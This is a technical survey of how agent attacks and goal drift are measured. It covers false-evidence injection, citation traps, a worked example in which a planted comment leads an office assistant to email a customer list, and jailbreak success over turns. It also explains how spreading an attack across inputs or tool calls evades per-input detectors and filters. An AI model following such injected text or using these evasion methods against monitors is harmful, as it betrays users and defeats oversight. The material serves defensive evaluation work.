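Hostile text doesn't need to tell the agent to do anything. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, placed a program between agents and their research tools that altered the results the tools returned. The agents had to judge whether claims were true and follow references from one academic paper to another. In about 11,000 runs, the altered results contained false evidence or false papers but no commands.

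For the first task, Zhan and colleagues replaced some of the ten passages that a search returned with false ones. They measured the drift rate, the share of the agent's verdicts that were wrong, excluding runs without a verdict. Without any false passages, five models averaged 7.9%. One false passage in ten raised this to 40.2%, three raised it to 55.8%, and five to 57.9%, so most of the increase came from the first false passage. Passages in the neutral style of a news agency misled the agents more often (54.8%) than formal, scholarly ones (42.4%) or hedged rumours (36.9%).

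The second task added invented papers whose references formed a loop. An agent that follows these references wastes its limited tool calls, whether or not it accepts the papers' claims. GPT-4o entered these loops in 94.6% of runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.3%. Once inside, the agents typically spent about half or more of their document retrievals on invented papers. This is also drift, because the agent's steps no longer advance the user's task, even though none of them is harmful in itself.

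Llama-3 had an entry rate of 5.6%, but it retrieved a paper and followed a reference in only 8 of 450 runs, and it entered the trap in 7 of those 8. An agent that barely uses its tools gives an attacker little opportunity to mislead it, so an average over all its runs makes it look more robust than it is.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting false evidence and avoiding traps are separate abilities, because a statistical model trained to predict success in one type of attack did little better than chance on the other. They also say that resistance to one type often increases vulnerability to the other, but each LLM's average results don't support this. Among the LLMs other than Llama-3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on both tests and Qwen2.5 did worst on both.

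In the same tests, five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average drift rate of 42.5% when half the passages were false, down from 58.4% for the older models. Their average trap entry rate was 72.7%, the same as for the four older models that regularly used their tools. But the newer models wasted less effort once inside a trap. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, entered 58% of the traps but spent under a fifth of its steps in them.

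### Drift without an attacker

An agent can lose track of its goal in a long episode even without hostile input. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this in a simulated investment fund, where the agent buys and sells shares over many trading quarters. Its system prompt gives it a goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of its holdings low. Each share serves either that goal or the competing goal of profit, but not both, so the agent's purchases show which goal it is pursuing.

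Arike and colleagues compared each run with a baseline run that had no competing pressure. If φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent puts into goal-aligned shares in the baseline, and φ_e is the share in the test run, then

drift = max(0, φ_b − φ_e)

An agent that invests 80% in line with its goal in the baseline and 60% in the test has a drift score of 0.2.

In one experiment, which resembles an objective-drifting attack, agents were told either to limit emissions or to maximise profit. They received news articles and emails from investors that argued for the other goal but never instructed them to change. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents assigned the emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for those assigned the profit goal. A stronger prompt, which told agents to pursue only their assigned goal and ignore the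 other, removed most of the drift.

In another experiment, there was no attacker, and the agent's system prompt contained instructions to pursue profit for a while and then return to limiting emissions. All four models drifted more after longer spells of pursuing profit, even with the stronger prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). The agents were worse at selling the shares they had bought in pursuit of profit than at choosing new ones. A monitor that checks only for bad actions would miss this kind of drift because it comes from a failure to act.

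To find out why agents drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with meaningless filler of the same length. The agents drifted much less in almost every case, so the distance from the original instruction does not explain the effect. They then replaced the agent's own earlier actions with random text, and drift grew with the number of replaced actions. They concluded that agents tend to repeat the pattern of what they have already done. The evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and an agent that copies random text instead of trading also gets a high drift score.

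*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct support, using the same simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under pressure from articles and emails, all the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. They then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. Some of the others appeared to recognise the right goal but still failed to sell the wrong shares.

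All the models inherited the same run by GPT-4o mini, and in a second simulation, a hospital emergency room, the effect depended heavily on the setting. Even so, the result is directly relevant to attacks that build up, because a model that resists every hostile email may still go along with a history of off-task actions. An attacker who gets an agent to take a few such actions may need less pressure to get the next. The tool-chain tests by Li and colleagues also gave agents a history they hadn't produced, which could have made the final call more likely.

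Menon and colleagues found that how reliably a model put the system prompt above a user's messages only partly matched how well it resisted inherited drift. When a user message contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run, consistent with their resistance to inherited drift. But Qwen3-235B came next, ahead of models that had resisted inherited drift better.

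*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents broke rules in their system prompts more often when pressure in their surroundings appealed to a safety-related value, such as security. Violations also increased with the number of steps, though less consistently. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Every model collapsed into unproductive loops in some runs, and the collapses were not clearly related to how full the context was. According to the survey, drift can also occur without hostile text, when software that compresses a long context silently removes part of what kept the agent to its goal.

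An attack's success rate can include failures that would have happened without the attack. This matters least when the attacker's goal is specific, such as a payment to a particular account, because an agent would almost never make that payment by accident. It matters more for objective drifting, where an agent could buy an overpriced product without seeing any hostile text. AgentLAB's success rate counts the cases in which the attacker's goal was reached and doesn't subtract those that would have occurred anyway.

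### Finding the step where drift begins

Drift onset is the first action that only the attacker's influence can explain. To find it, researchers compare the attacked run with a clean run of the same task. Suppose a supplier has planted a comment in the sales report that directs the office assistant to a note in the mailbox, and the note asks for the customer list:

| Step | Clean run | Attacked run |
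|---|---|---|
| 1 | search for the report | search for the report |
| 2 | open the report | open the report, with the planted comment |
| 3 | search the mailbox for messages about the report | search the mailbox and find the supplier's note |
| 4 | email the summary to the managers | email the summary to the managers |
| 5 | (finished) | email the customer list to the supplier |

The assistant reads the first hostile text at step 2 and first does something for the attacker at step 5. Yang and colleagues, who developed the CODEL defence, call the gap between these steps the attack latency:

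Λ = t_dev − t_inj

Here Λ is 5 − 2 = 3. The step t_inj is known because the experimenters choose where to put the hostile text. To find t_dev, a language model reads both runs and picks the first action that only the injected text can explain. It must ignore any action that also appears in the clean run.

That rule is sensible, but it can place the onset too late. In the example, the planted comment may have caused the mailbox search at step 3, but the rule doesn't count that step as the onset because the clean run contains a similar search. Task injection makes this problem worse because it is designed to use intermediate actions that the user's task could plausibly require.

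Yang and colleagues checked their judge against labels from three human experts, using 80 runs from each of three benchmarks. In 90% to 94% of cases, the judge was right about whether the attack had succeeded. Yang and colleagues also report 100% consistency for the step at which the agent turned, but this means only that the chosen step passed a feasibility check, not that people would have chosen the same step.

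Chance is a further difficulty, since an agent can act differently in two runs of exactly the same episode. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured how much by replaying AgentDojo episodes up to the step where the agent has just read the injection. From that point they let the agent continue several times, executing its tool calls each time, and recorded whether it followed the injection. If p(s) is the share of continuations from state s that do so, and ȳ is the share across all states, then

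V = Var[p(s)] / (ȳ(1 − ȳ))

is the part of the variation in outcomes that was already fixed when the agent read the text. For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 when the model acted without written reasoning and 0.62 when it reasoned first. With reasoning switched on, two runs of the same attacked task disagreed up to 35% of the time.

A difference between one clean run and one attacked run may have nothing to do with the attack. To check, an experimenter could continue the episode repeatedly from the same state, using the hostile text in one set of runs and the original text in another, then look for the first step at which the two sets of actions clearly differ. This requires many more runs. Jia and colleagues estimate that, on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, it takes 3 to 11 runs per task just to establish with 90% reliability whether Qwen3-8B with reasoning usually follows an injection.

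They also found that the decision forms gradually before the agent acts. In the banking tasks, they cut off the model's reasoning at various points and had the model continue several times from each point. The first 30% of the reasoning resolved about 36% of the uncertainty about the decision that remained when the agent read the injection, and the first 70% resolved about 62%. An onset defined by the agent's first action therefore comes later than the change in reasoning that led to that action.

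For some routes, a clean comparison is hard to define. When a malicious user persuades an agent or leads it through a chain of calls, there is no honest user's task to run without the attack, so the experimenter has to compare the agent's actions with the rules it works under. In a tool chain, every action before the last may comply with those rules. For memory poisoning, the comparison requires a copy of the agent's memory from before the hostile text arrived, as well as a clean run of the current task. Objective drifting may be a matter of degree, as when an agent gradually puts less of its budget into the right shares. Arike and colleagues use a score that measures this kind of change without identifying any one step as its beginning. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise describes goal drift as emerging gradually from actions that are each plausible in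 context.

Synthetic data avoids uncertainty about when drift begins by fixing the starting step in advance. For AgentDrift, a collection by Pinjari and Saint-Germain, a model wrote 5,536 attacked trajectories, each following a preset pattern of step labels. In some, every step after the injection serves the attacker. In others, the agent does so for one or two steps and then returns to the user's task, so its final steps look normal. The labels record exactly which steps serve the attacker, so they can be used to test detectors. But each trajectory contains only one injection, so the collection has no examples of drift that builds up from several hostile inputs.

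## How failure and evasion are tracked step by step

An attack success rate is the share of episodes in which the attacker wins by the horizon, regardless of when each win happens. Suppose two agents fail in a quarter of attacked episodes, one usually at the first step and the other usually at the twentieth. The second agent gives a detector or human supervisor far more time to intervene, and it would look almost perfectly safe in a ten-step test. Some researchers measure such differences with survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment.

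### Cumulative failure, survival and hazard

Let T be the step at which the attacker first reaches the goal in an episode, with T infinite if that never happens. Three functions describe the distribution of T:

F(s) = Pr(T ≤ s)

S(s) = Pr(T > s) = 1 − F(s)

h(s) = Pr(T = s | T ≥ s)

The cumulative failure curve F is the share of episodes in which the agent has failed by step s. At the horizon, F equals the attack success rate. The survival curve S is the share of episodes in which the agent has not failed by step s. The hazard h is the chance that the agent fails at step s if it has not failed before.

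Suppose a tester attacks an agent in 100 episodes of five steps each:

| Step | Episodes still at risk | First failures | Hazard | Cumulative failure | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 2% | 98% |
| 2 | 98 | 6 | 6.1% | 8% | 92% |
| 3 | 92 | 9 | 9.8% | 17% | 83% |
| 4 | 83 | 5 | 6.0% | 22% | 78% |
| 5 | 78 | 3 | 3.8% | 25% | 75% |

The hazard at each step is the number of first failures at that step divided by the number of episodes still at risk. It is highest at step 3, at 9/92, which cannot be seen from the final figure of 25%. A defender limited to one extra check per episode would probably put it at step 3.

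The fall in the hazard after step 3 is harder to interpret. The agent may have become more suspicious as the attack went on, but the hazard can also fall without any change in the agent, because the episodes most vulnerable to the attack tend to fail first and leave the more resistant ones. If half the episodes had a constant hazard of 20% and the other half a hazard of zero, the overall hazard would be 10% at the first step, 8.9% at the second and 7.8% at the third.

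*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) estimated hazards for agents that were not under attack. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward, which ended the episode, or wait for a larger one. Taking the small reward counted as a failure. Across 84,540 episodes, the eight models differed in when they failed as well as how often. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had nearly flat hazards. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 tended to fail early, while Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral Small had a second period of high risk late in the episode, which a shorter test could miss.

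To compare experimental conditions, Bogdanov and colleagues fitted a regression to the hazard:

log[h_i(t) / (1 − h_i(t))] = α_t + x_iᵀβ

Here α_t is a baseline for step t, x_i describes the condition and model in episode i, and β contains the effect of each factor. Telling an agent to act as a child multiplied its odds of failing at any step by 8.65 compared with telling it to act as an adult. A single multiplier is accurate only if a factor has the same effect at every step, which is doubtful for the choice of model because the models' hazards changed differently from step to step.

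### Episodes that end early

Some episodes stop before the horizon for reasons unrelated to the attack, such as a crashed server. The tester knows that the agent had not failed by then, but not whether it would have failed later. Statisticians call these episodes censored. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the survival curve includes each episode for as long as the tester could observe it:

Ŝ(s) = ∏ (1 − d_k / n_k), over all steps k ≤ s

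where d_k is the number of first failures at step k and n_k is the number of episodes still at risk. In the example, no episode ends early, so the estimate is just the observed survival of 75%.

If 10 of the 92 episodes that survived step 2 crash before step 3, and the same failures occur in the rest, the numbers at risk at the last three steps become 82, 73 and 68, and the estimated failure rate by step 5 rises to 27.1%. Counting the crashed episodes as successful resistance would underestimate the rate at 25%, while dropping them would overestimate it at 27.8% by ignoring the two steps they survived.

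The estimate is reliable only if the episode stops for a reason unrelated to the agent's risk of failure, such as a random crash. This condition doesn't hold when an attacker gives up because the agent keeps refusing, or when the agent finishes the user's task and stops. An agent that has finished can no longer fail in that episode, so the tester should count it as surviving to the horizon.

Greenwood's formula gives the uncertainty of the estimate:

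Var[Ŝ(s)] ≈ Ŝ(s)² Σ d_k / (n_k(n_k − d_k)), over all steps k ≤ s

For the original 100 episodes, it gives a 95% margin of about 8.5 percentage points on the failure rate of 25%.

### Summarising the curve in one number

Talokar and colleagues summarise a failure curve with a measure they call Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery (RMJD). It is the sum of the cumulative curve up to the attacker's budget B:

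RMJD(B) = F(1) + F(2) + … + F(B)

In the example, with a budget of five steps, this is 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.17 + 0.22 + 0.25 = 0.74. Episodes without a failure add nothing. Earlier failures count for more, because an episode that fails at step 1 adds to all five terms and one that fails at step 5 adds only to the last.

A more familiar summary is the mean step of failure among the episodes that failed, which here is 3.04. It is misleading because it ignores the 75 episodes without a failure. If a new defence prevented every failure from step 3 onwards, the attack success rate would fall from 25% to 8% and the restricted mean from 0.74 to 0.34, so the agent would be safer. But the mean step of failure would drop from 3.04 to 1.75, as if the agent now failed sooner. If instead twice as many episodes failed at each step, the mean would stay at 3.04 even though the agent failed in half of all episodes.

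If m is the mean step of failure among failures, the two measures are related by

RMJD(B) = F(B) × (B + 1 − m)

The restricted mean depends on both how often and how early an agent fails, so different curves can give nearly the same value. Fifteen failures at step 1 and none afterwards would give 0.75, almost the same as the 25 failures in the example. The restricted mean is therefore best reported alongside the curve.

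The same arithmetic shows a problem in the results of Bogdanov and colleagues. They report a median time to failure of about 17 steps and describe it as the median among agents that failed. If half the failures had come at step 17 or later, the average time to failure would have been at least 8.5 steps. But the average survival time they report, 16.47 steps, implies that the average failure came within about the first five steps, and more than a third of the failures happened at the first step.

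### What STING's clock measures

RMJD comes from STING, which measures time in strategies tried rather than steps. A strategy is a complete plan of up to ten turns, so an attack that uses all ten strategies can last 100 turns. Each strategy has its own interaction history, so it corresponds to an attempt as defined here. A strategy that succeeds after three turns counts the same as one that needs all ten. STING's RMJD therefore reflects how many strategies an attacker needs, which may differ from how long an agent resists within one episode.

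Talokar and colleagues plotted cumulative failure curves, which they call discovery curves, for five models. Qwen3-Next failed most readily, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the order was the same whatever the number of strategies. Attacks with the same final success rate can differ widely in how early they succeed. The final rate against GPT-5.1 in English was 44.3%, which is compatible with any RMJD from 0.44, if every success came on the tenth strategy, to 4.43, if every success came on the first.

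The confidence intervals on these curves are probably too narrow because they assume the 176 prompts are independent. The prompts are 44 harmful tasks in four versions each, and an agent that fails on one version is likely to fail on the others.

Talokar and colleagues also used hazards to compare attack languages. Their model gives every harmful task i its own baseline, so that differences in difficulty between tasks do not distort the comparison:

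h_i(s | x) = h_i⁰(s) exp(βᵀx)

exp(βᵀx) is the hazard ratio for a language relative to English. For Qwen3-Next, the 95% interval for Telugu's ratio was 0.44 to 0.74, so each strategy was less likely to succeed in Telugu than in English. For Gemini 3 Flash, the interval for Urdu was 1.18 to 2.08. No language clearly differed from English for GPT-5.1.

According to Talokar and colleagues, the ratio for Telugu seems to be low mainly because Qwen3-Next used the tools imperfectly, so their output did not achieve what the attacker wanted. The low ratio therefore does not mean that the model was more careful in Telugu, since a low hazard can reflect incompetence as well as resistance.

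### Evasion and undetected success

A detector adds a second event to follow. Let A be the step at which the detector raises its first alarm, with A infinite if it never does. Then

E(s) = Pr(A > s)

U(s) = Pr(T ≤ s and T < A)

The evasion rate E is the share of attacked episodes with no alarm by step s. The undetected success rate U is the share in which the attacker has reached the goal before any alarm. The formula for U assumes that the detector checks each tool call before the program executes it, so an alarm at the same step as the harm is in time. For a detector that checks only the results of tool calls, the second condition would be T ≤ A.

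Suppose the tester runs a detector during the same 100 episodes and has it log alarms without stopping the agent. It flags 40 episodes by step 5. The other 60 have no alarm, so the evasion rate is 60%. The attacker reaches the goal in 25 episodes, and an alarm comes first in 10 of them, so the undetected success rate is 15%.

In the other 30 flagged episodes, the alarm came after the harm or there was no harm. A detector can therefore have a low evasion rate and still raise most of its alarms too late. With the attack success rate fixed at 25% and evasion at 60%, undetected success could be anywhere from 0%, if an alarm preceded every harm, to 25%, if none did. Multiplying the two rates gives the correct 15% here only because the detector caught the same share of harmful episodes in time (10 of 25) as it flagged overall (40 of 100).

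Every episode in this test contained an attack, so an alarm is not a false alarm even if the agent resisted. The tester also needs episodes without attacks to measure false alarms, because a detector that flagged everything would have an evasion rate of zero but be useless.

Logging alarms without stopping the agent lets the tester see what happens after each alarm. If the detector had stopped the agent at each alarm, the tester would have seen 15 harms and 40 interrupted episodes, without knowing that 10 of the interruptions had prevented a harm. Treating the interrupted episodes as censored would not solve this, because a useful detector interrupts riskier episodes more often. However, an adaptive attacker may change tactics after being blocked, so results from a detector that only logs alarms may not hold once it starts intervening.

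### Failure over turns in BLINDSPOT

BLINDSPOT, the benchmark by Asif and colleagues, measures failure under several turn limits. These are the unsafe completion rates, in per cent, for five of its 13 models:

| Agent's model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 11 | 17 | 22 |
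| Mistral Large 3 | 18 | 35 | 47 | 58 |

A one-turn test of GPT-4o would find less than a quarter of the unsafe completions that occur at full length. If the four rates are points on one failure curve, GPT-4o's risk of failing at a given turn, having not failed earlier, fell from 5% at the first turn to about 2% per turn from the second to the fourth, and 1.7% per turn from the fifth to the eighth. Total failures keep rising because the attacker gets more chances.

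That reading depends on the attacker behaving the same way under every turn limit, which may not be true. The attacker's instructions include the limit, so an attacker with one turn may ask for the prohibited action immediately, while one with many turns may begin with harmless requests.

This could also explain an apparent conflict in the results. Asif and colleagues plot when 16 unsafe trajectories failed. None failed in the first four turns, 3 had failed by turn 5, 8 by turn 11, 13 by turn 13, and all 16 by turn 19. Yet GPT-4o's failure rate with a four-turn limit was half its rate at full length. If half of all failures came in the first four turns, the chance of finding none among 16 would be about 1 in 65,000. The 16 trajectories may also be unrepresentative in some other way. In any case, the timing curve covers only trajectories that failed, so it would reach 100% for any agent, however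 safe, and does not measure how likely an agent is to fail.

Asif and colleagues also measure what happens after an agent first refuses the prohibited request. The post-refusal failure rate is the share of those trajectories that later end in an unsafe completion:

PFR = N(refused, then unsafe) / N(refused)

The rate was 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 27% for GPT-4o and 60% for Mistral Large 3. Of all GPT-4o's attacked trajectories, 22% contained an unsafe completion and 15% contained one that followed a refusal. A test that ended at the first refusal would therefore have missed about two thirds of GPT-4o's failures.

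The corresponding figures for the strongest models are inconsistent. GPT-5.6 Sol refused and then failed in 4% of attacked trajectories, but its total rate of unsafe completion was 2%. The total should include those trajectories, so the two figures must come from different samples or one of them is wrong. The figures for GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.6 have the same problem.

### Failure over repeated runs

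An evaluation can also track failure across repeated runs. BLINDSPOT's Fail@k is the share of combinations of scenario and attack family that produce at least one unsafe completion in k runs. For GPT-4o, it rose from 23% after one run to 35% after three, 42% after five and 51% after ten. If every combination had the same 23% chance of failing in each run, about 93% would have failed at least once in ten runs. The actual figure was much lower because failures were concentrated in certain combinations. Treating Fail@k as a failure curve gives a hazard of 23% on the first run but only about 3% per run from the sixth to the tenth.

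GPT-4o did not change between these runs, and each run started afresh. The falling hazard therefore comes from the mixture of easy and hard cases, as in the example with two kinds of episode. Within a single episode, the same effect could easily look like the agent becoming more cautious.

### Turn limits and optimisation steps in AgentLAB

Jiang and colleagues compared the effect of adding turns with that of adding optimisation steps, in which the attacker revises its text. They tested intent hijacking and task injection against GPT-4o and Qwen-3. Attack success rose steeply with the number of turns and more gradually with the number of optimisation steps. Because turns and optimisation steps are different units, it would be fairer to plot success against a common measure, such as the number of model calls or the money spent.

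They also report Turn to Success, the average number of turns in successful attacks. Like the mean step of failure in the worked example, it excludes every episode in which the attack failed. It also depends on the turn limit, so the averages for intent hijacking and tool chaining are not directly comparable because their limits were very different.

### Judge errors and attackers that stop attacking

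A judge that checks every step can wrongly report at any of them that an attack succeeded. If it does so at 1% of safe steps, it will record an agent failure in about 5% of safe five-step episodes and 18% of safe twenty-step episodes. Judge error alone can therefore make an agent look less safe in a longer test. If the judge misses a real success, the attack continues and the judge records the failure too late or not at all.

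*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) examined judge error in attacks on chat models that had no tools. An attacker model pursued five harmful objectives against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, in one conversation of up to ten turns per model and objective. Three judges scored each reply from 1 (a firm refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the attack counted as successful if the median score was at least 4. The judges disagreed most often about whether a reply was a firm or a soft refusal, which didn't affect the success rate. But Owiredu-Ashley found that relying on one judge would have produced a wrong result in several unsuccessful turns.

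"Wrong" here means different from the median, since no human checked the scores. The three judges were also the three models under test, so one judge was always grading its own reply. Because each judge was given only the latest reply, the panel could have missed harmful content spread over several turns.

STING's results depended less on the quality of its judges. When Talokar and colleagues replaced the judges with a smaller model, the average AgentHarm score stayed within three points of the original. A separate set of rules computes this score from the agent's tool calls. Replacing the attacker and strategist as well reduced the score from 69.7 to 58.8, and almost all of that drop came from replacing the strategist.

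The attacker can also become weaker during a conversation. In early ADVERSA tests with 30 turns, the attacker model began to drift from its objective after about 15, and it eventually did little more than thank the other model for its insights. A falling hazard in those conversations would be weak evidence of the target's resistance. Owiredu-Ashley cut the limit to ten turns and told the attacker to stay on task. The attacker still refused to write a message three times, all in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those turns count towards the length of the conversation even though Gemini faced no attack in them.

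### Turns after success, small samples and stopping rules

Four of ADVERSA's 15 conversations succeeded, three on the first turn and one on the second. The average turn of success was 1.25, and Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the opening message mattered more than persistence in this setting. The other 11 ran to ten turns without success. That is weak evidence that persistence fails, because even if 24% of such conversations eventually succeeded, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 11.

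Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PsychJail*, also found that successes clustered in the early turns, with a much larger sample. They trained an attacker to use persuasion techniques on four small chat models and tested it with 543 harmful requests per model. The average turn of success ranged from 1.20 to 1.37, partly because the training rewarded the attacker more for succeeding sooner.

Llama-3.1-8B was the hardest model to break within three turns, with an attack success rate of 79.7%, yet it had the lowest average, 1.20. Mistral-7B had the highest average, 1.37, although 93.6% of attacks on it had succeeded by the third turn. Its average was higher because the attacker kept succeeding after a failed first turn. The second-turn hazard, the share of conversations surviving the first turn that were broken on the second, was 76% for Mistral-7B and 34% for Llama-3.1-8B.

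The attacker in PsychJail normally continued for five turns even when it had already succeeded, so most of the later turns came after the success and could not have contributed to it. An average over whole conversations would mainly describe the attacker's behavior after it had succeeded. Feng and colleagues therefore looked for effective techniques only in turns up to and including the first success. Evaluating detectors requires the same care, since an alarm during the cleanup after a harmful payment should not count as timely.

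Splitting results by turn, technique and model produces very small groups. Feng and colleagues did not interpret groups with fewer than 15 observations, because at that size the 95% margin of error can reach about 25 percentage points. BLINDSPOT's timing curve is based on only 16 trajectories, so its finding that half the failures had occurred by turn 11 has a margin of roughly 25 points either way. Estimates for later turns are especially unreliable because fewer episodes remain and, as Feng and colleagues point out, those that do tend to involve harder requests.

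Stopping rules can also affect measures that don't involve time. STING stops testing a prompt as soon as one strategy succeeds, which doesn't distort a curve of first successes. But Talokar and colleagues also report the highest AgentHarm score that any strategy achieved on each prompt. An agent has only one chance to produce a high score if the first strategy succeeds, but ten if none does. The rule therefore tends to understate the difference between weak and robust agents on that score.

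## Why detectors that read one input at a time miss spread-out attacks

The simplest detectors check each message or tool result separately. Such a detector gives each input x a score s(x), which is higher for text that resembles known attacks, and raises an alarm if s(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold the operator chooses. It keeps no record of earlier inputs, so in the office example its score for the supplier's comment in the sales report does not affect its later score for the supplier's email. If both scores fall just below τ, the detector raises no alarm and the assistant reads both texts.

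### The arithmetic of repeated checks

Let p be the chance that the detector flags a given hostile input. If its mistakes are independent from one input to the next, the chance that it flags at least one of k hostile inputs is

D = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a detector has a p = 5% chance of flagging each hostile input and an attack uses k = 10 of them, the chance that it flags at least one is D = 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Spreading an attack over more inputs gives the detector more chances, so it helps the attacker only if each piece is much harder to detect than the whole attack in one input. If the detector would catch a one-input version 60% of the time, a ten-input version is harder to catch only if the detector's chance of flagging each input is below 8.8%.

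False alarms accumulate in the same way. If the detector wrongly flags a harmless input with probability q, it flags an innocent episode of n steps with probability

F = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 1% and n = 50, F is 39%. This calculation counts an episode as flagged if any step triggers an alarm, as does *DreamGuard* (2026), a study of agent guardrails.

If 10 of the 50 inputs in an attacked episode are hostile, false alarms on the 40 harmless ones raise the chance of at least one alarm from 40% to 60%. But if one episode in a thousand contains an attack, only about one in 660 flagged episodes will contain one. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) points out that someone has to investigate each false alarm before dismissing it.

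The independence assumption overstates how often the detector catches an attack. If it misses one message in a certain style, it will probably miss the next one in that style, and an adaptive attacker keeps using whatever worked. Suppose half of all attacks have a 10% chance of being caught on each input and the other half are never caught. The average is still 5% per input, but over ten inputs the detector catches 33% of attacks instead of 40%. False alarms also cluster, for example when an agent opens the same odd-looking file several times, so the false-alarm rate per episode is below 39%. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), a method for controlling the risk of agent errors, avoids the assumption by treating the whole run as one statistical unit.

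A detector's misses can be far from independent. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on web pages with and without injections, giving each page to the detector in three text formats. The open model GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.7% of attacks in its best format and 87.7% in at least one of the three. If its misses had been independent across formats, it would have caught about 97% in at least one, judging by its accuracy in each. All three formats contained the same injection, so misses on different inputs may overlap less.

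### What a lower threshold costs

Lowering τ catches more hostile inputs but also flags more harmless ones. The exact exchange depends on how the scores are distributed. As an illustration, suppose that hostile and harmless inputs both have bell-shaped score distributions with the same spread, and that one threshold gives the 5% and 1% rates used above. Moving the threshold then has these effects:

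| Threshold | Hostile inputs flagged | Harmless inputs flagged | Attacks caught over 10 hostile inputs | Innocent 50-step episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 0.8% | 0.1% | 8% | 5% |
| Original | 5% | 1% | 40% | 39% |
| Lower | 21% | 6.6% | 90% | 97% |

No threshold makes this detector useful. A threshold that catches 90% of attacks also flags almost every benign episode, and one that flags only 5% of benign episodes misses more than 90% of attacks.

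Real detectors can separate individual inputs much better than this, but the same tradeoff applies. On the HTML pages in BrowseSafe++, GPT-6 Astra flagged about 97% of attacked pages and 14% of harmless ones, while Claude Opus 5.5 flagged about 80% and 4%. If false alarms were independent, an agent that read 20 harmless pages would trigger at least one alarm 95% of the time with GPT-6 Astra as the detector and 56% of the time with Claude Opus 5.5. A small detector that Chen and colleagues trained on pairs of attacked and clean pages flagged only 1.35% of harmless HTML pages, which still gives a 24% chance of at least one false alarm over 20 pages. Ordinary browsing may cause fewer false alarms, because many of the harmless test pages were made by removing the injection from pages that a commercial browser's detector had flagged.

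The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. If it deletes the flagged text, the agent may lose something it needs. *StateFence* (2026) tested this on agents that help security teams analyse attacks, where the evidence contains suspicious text. A broad filter cut a Claude-based agent's task success rate from 98.4% to 57.8%. If the system blocks the action instead, the user's task may fail. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tested agents that act in physical environments, Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.7% of safe tasks when it checked what the agent perceived and 18.4% when it checked the agent's plan. Task completion was closely related to the false-alarm rate.

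An operator can set a limit on false alarms per episode and choose the alert threshold to meet it. *E-valuator* (2025) provides a statistical method for this, because scores for individual steps do not by themselves guarantee any error rate for the whole run. But a strict limit can prevent the detector from raising any alerts. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which warns of ordinary task failures rather than attacks, allowed false alarms in at most 10% of successful episodes. In 25 of 48 test runs, its monitor never raised an alert, because successful episodes reached the highest risk level so often that alerting even at that level alone would have exceeded the limit.

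Even when a detector reads the earlier steps too, there is still a tradeoff between missing attacks and blocking runs in which no attack succeeded. *SkillHarm* (2026) describes a guard that checks every step together with the previous ones. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the guard, it missed 4% to 12% of successful attacks but blocked 40% to 42% of runs in which no attack succeeded. With Claude Sonnet 5, it missed 36% to 44% and blocked 14% to 26%.

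### Attacks with no hostile input

The requests in a tool chain can each be ordinary but harmful in combination. The dishonest employee's chain has two requests, one to copy customer records into the drafts folder and then one to share that folder with a consultant. Suppose each occurs in 5% of honest episodes, independently of the other. A detector without memory can stop this attack only by flagging every request of one kind, which would flag 5% of honest episodes. A detector that remembers the first request when it reads the second can flag only the combination, which occurs in 0.25% of honest episodes (0.05 × 0.05).

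The attacker can also choose among many such combinations. A detector that flagged one common request from each of twenty pairs would flag 64% of honest episodes. In the extreme case, the attacker's inputs have the same distribution of scores as harmless ones, so p = q at every threshold and the detector does no better than raising alarms at random.

In *Transient Turn Injection*, Rayhan and Jahan (2026) describe the attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker tries to extract as much sensitive information as possible from a chat model while ensuring that a safety filter rates every reply as safe. The filter could judge each reply correctly by its own standard and still let the whole attack through.

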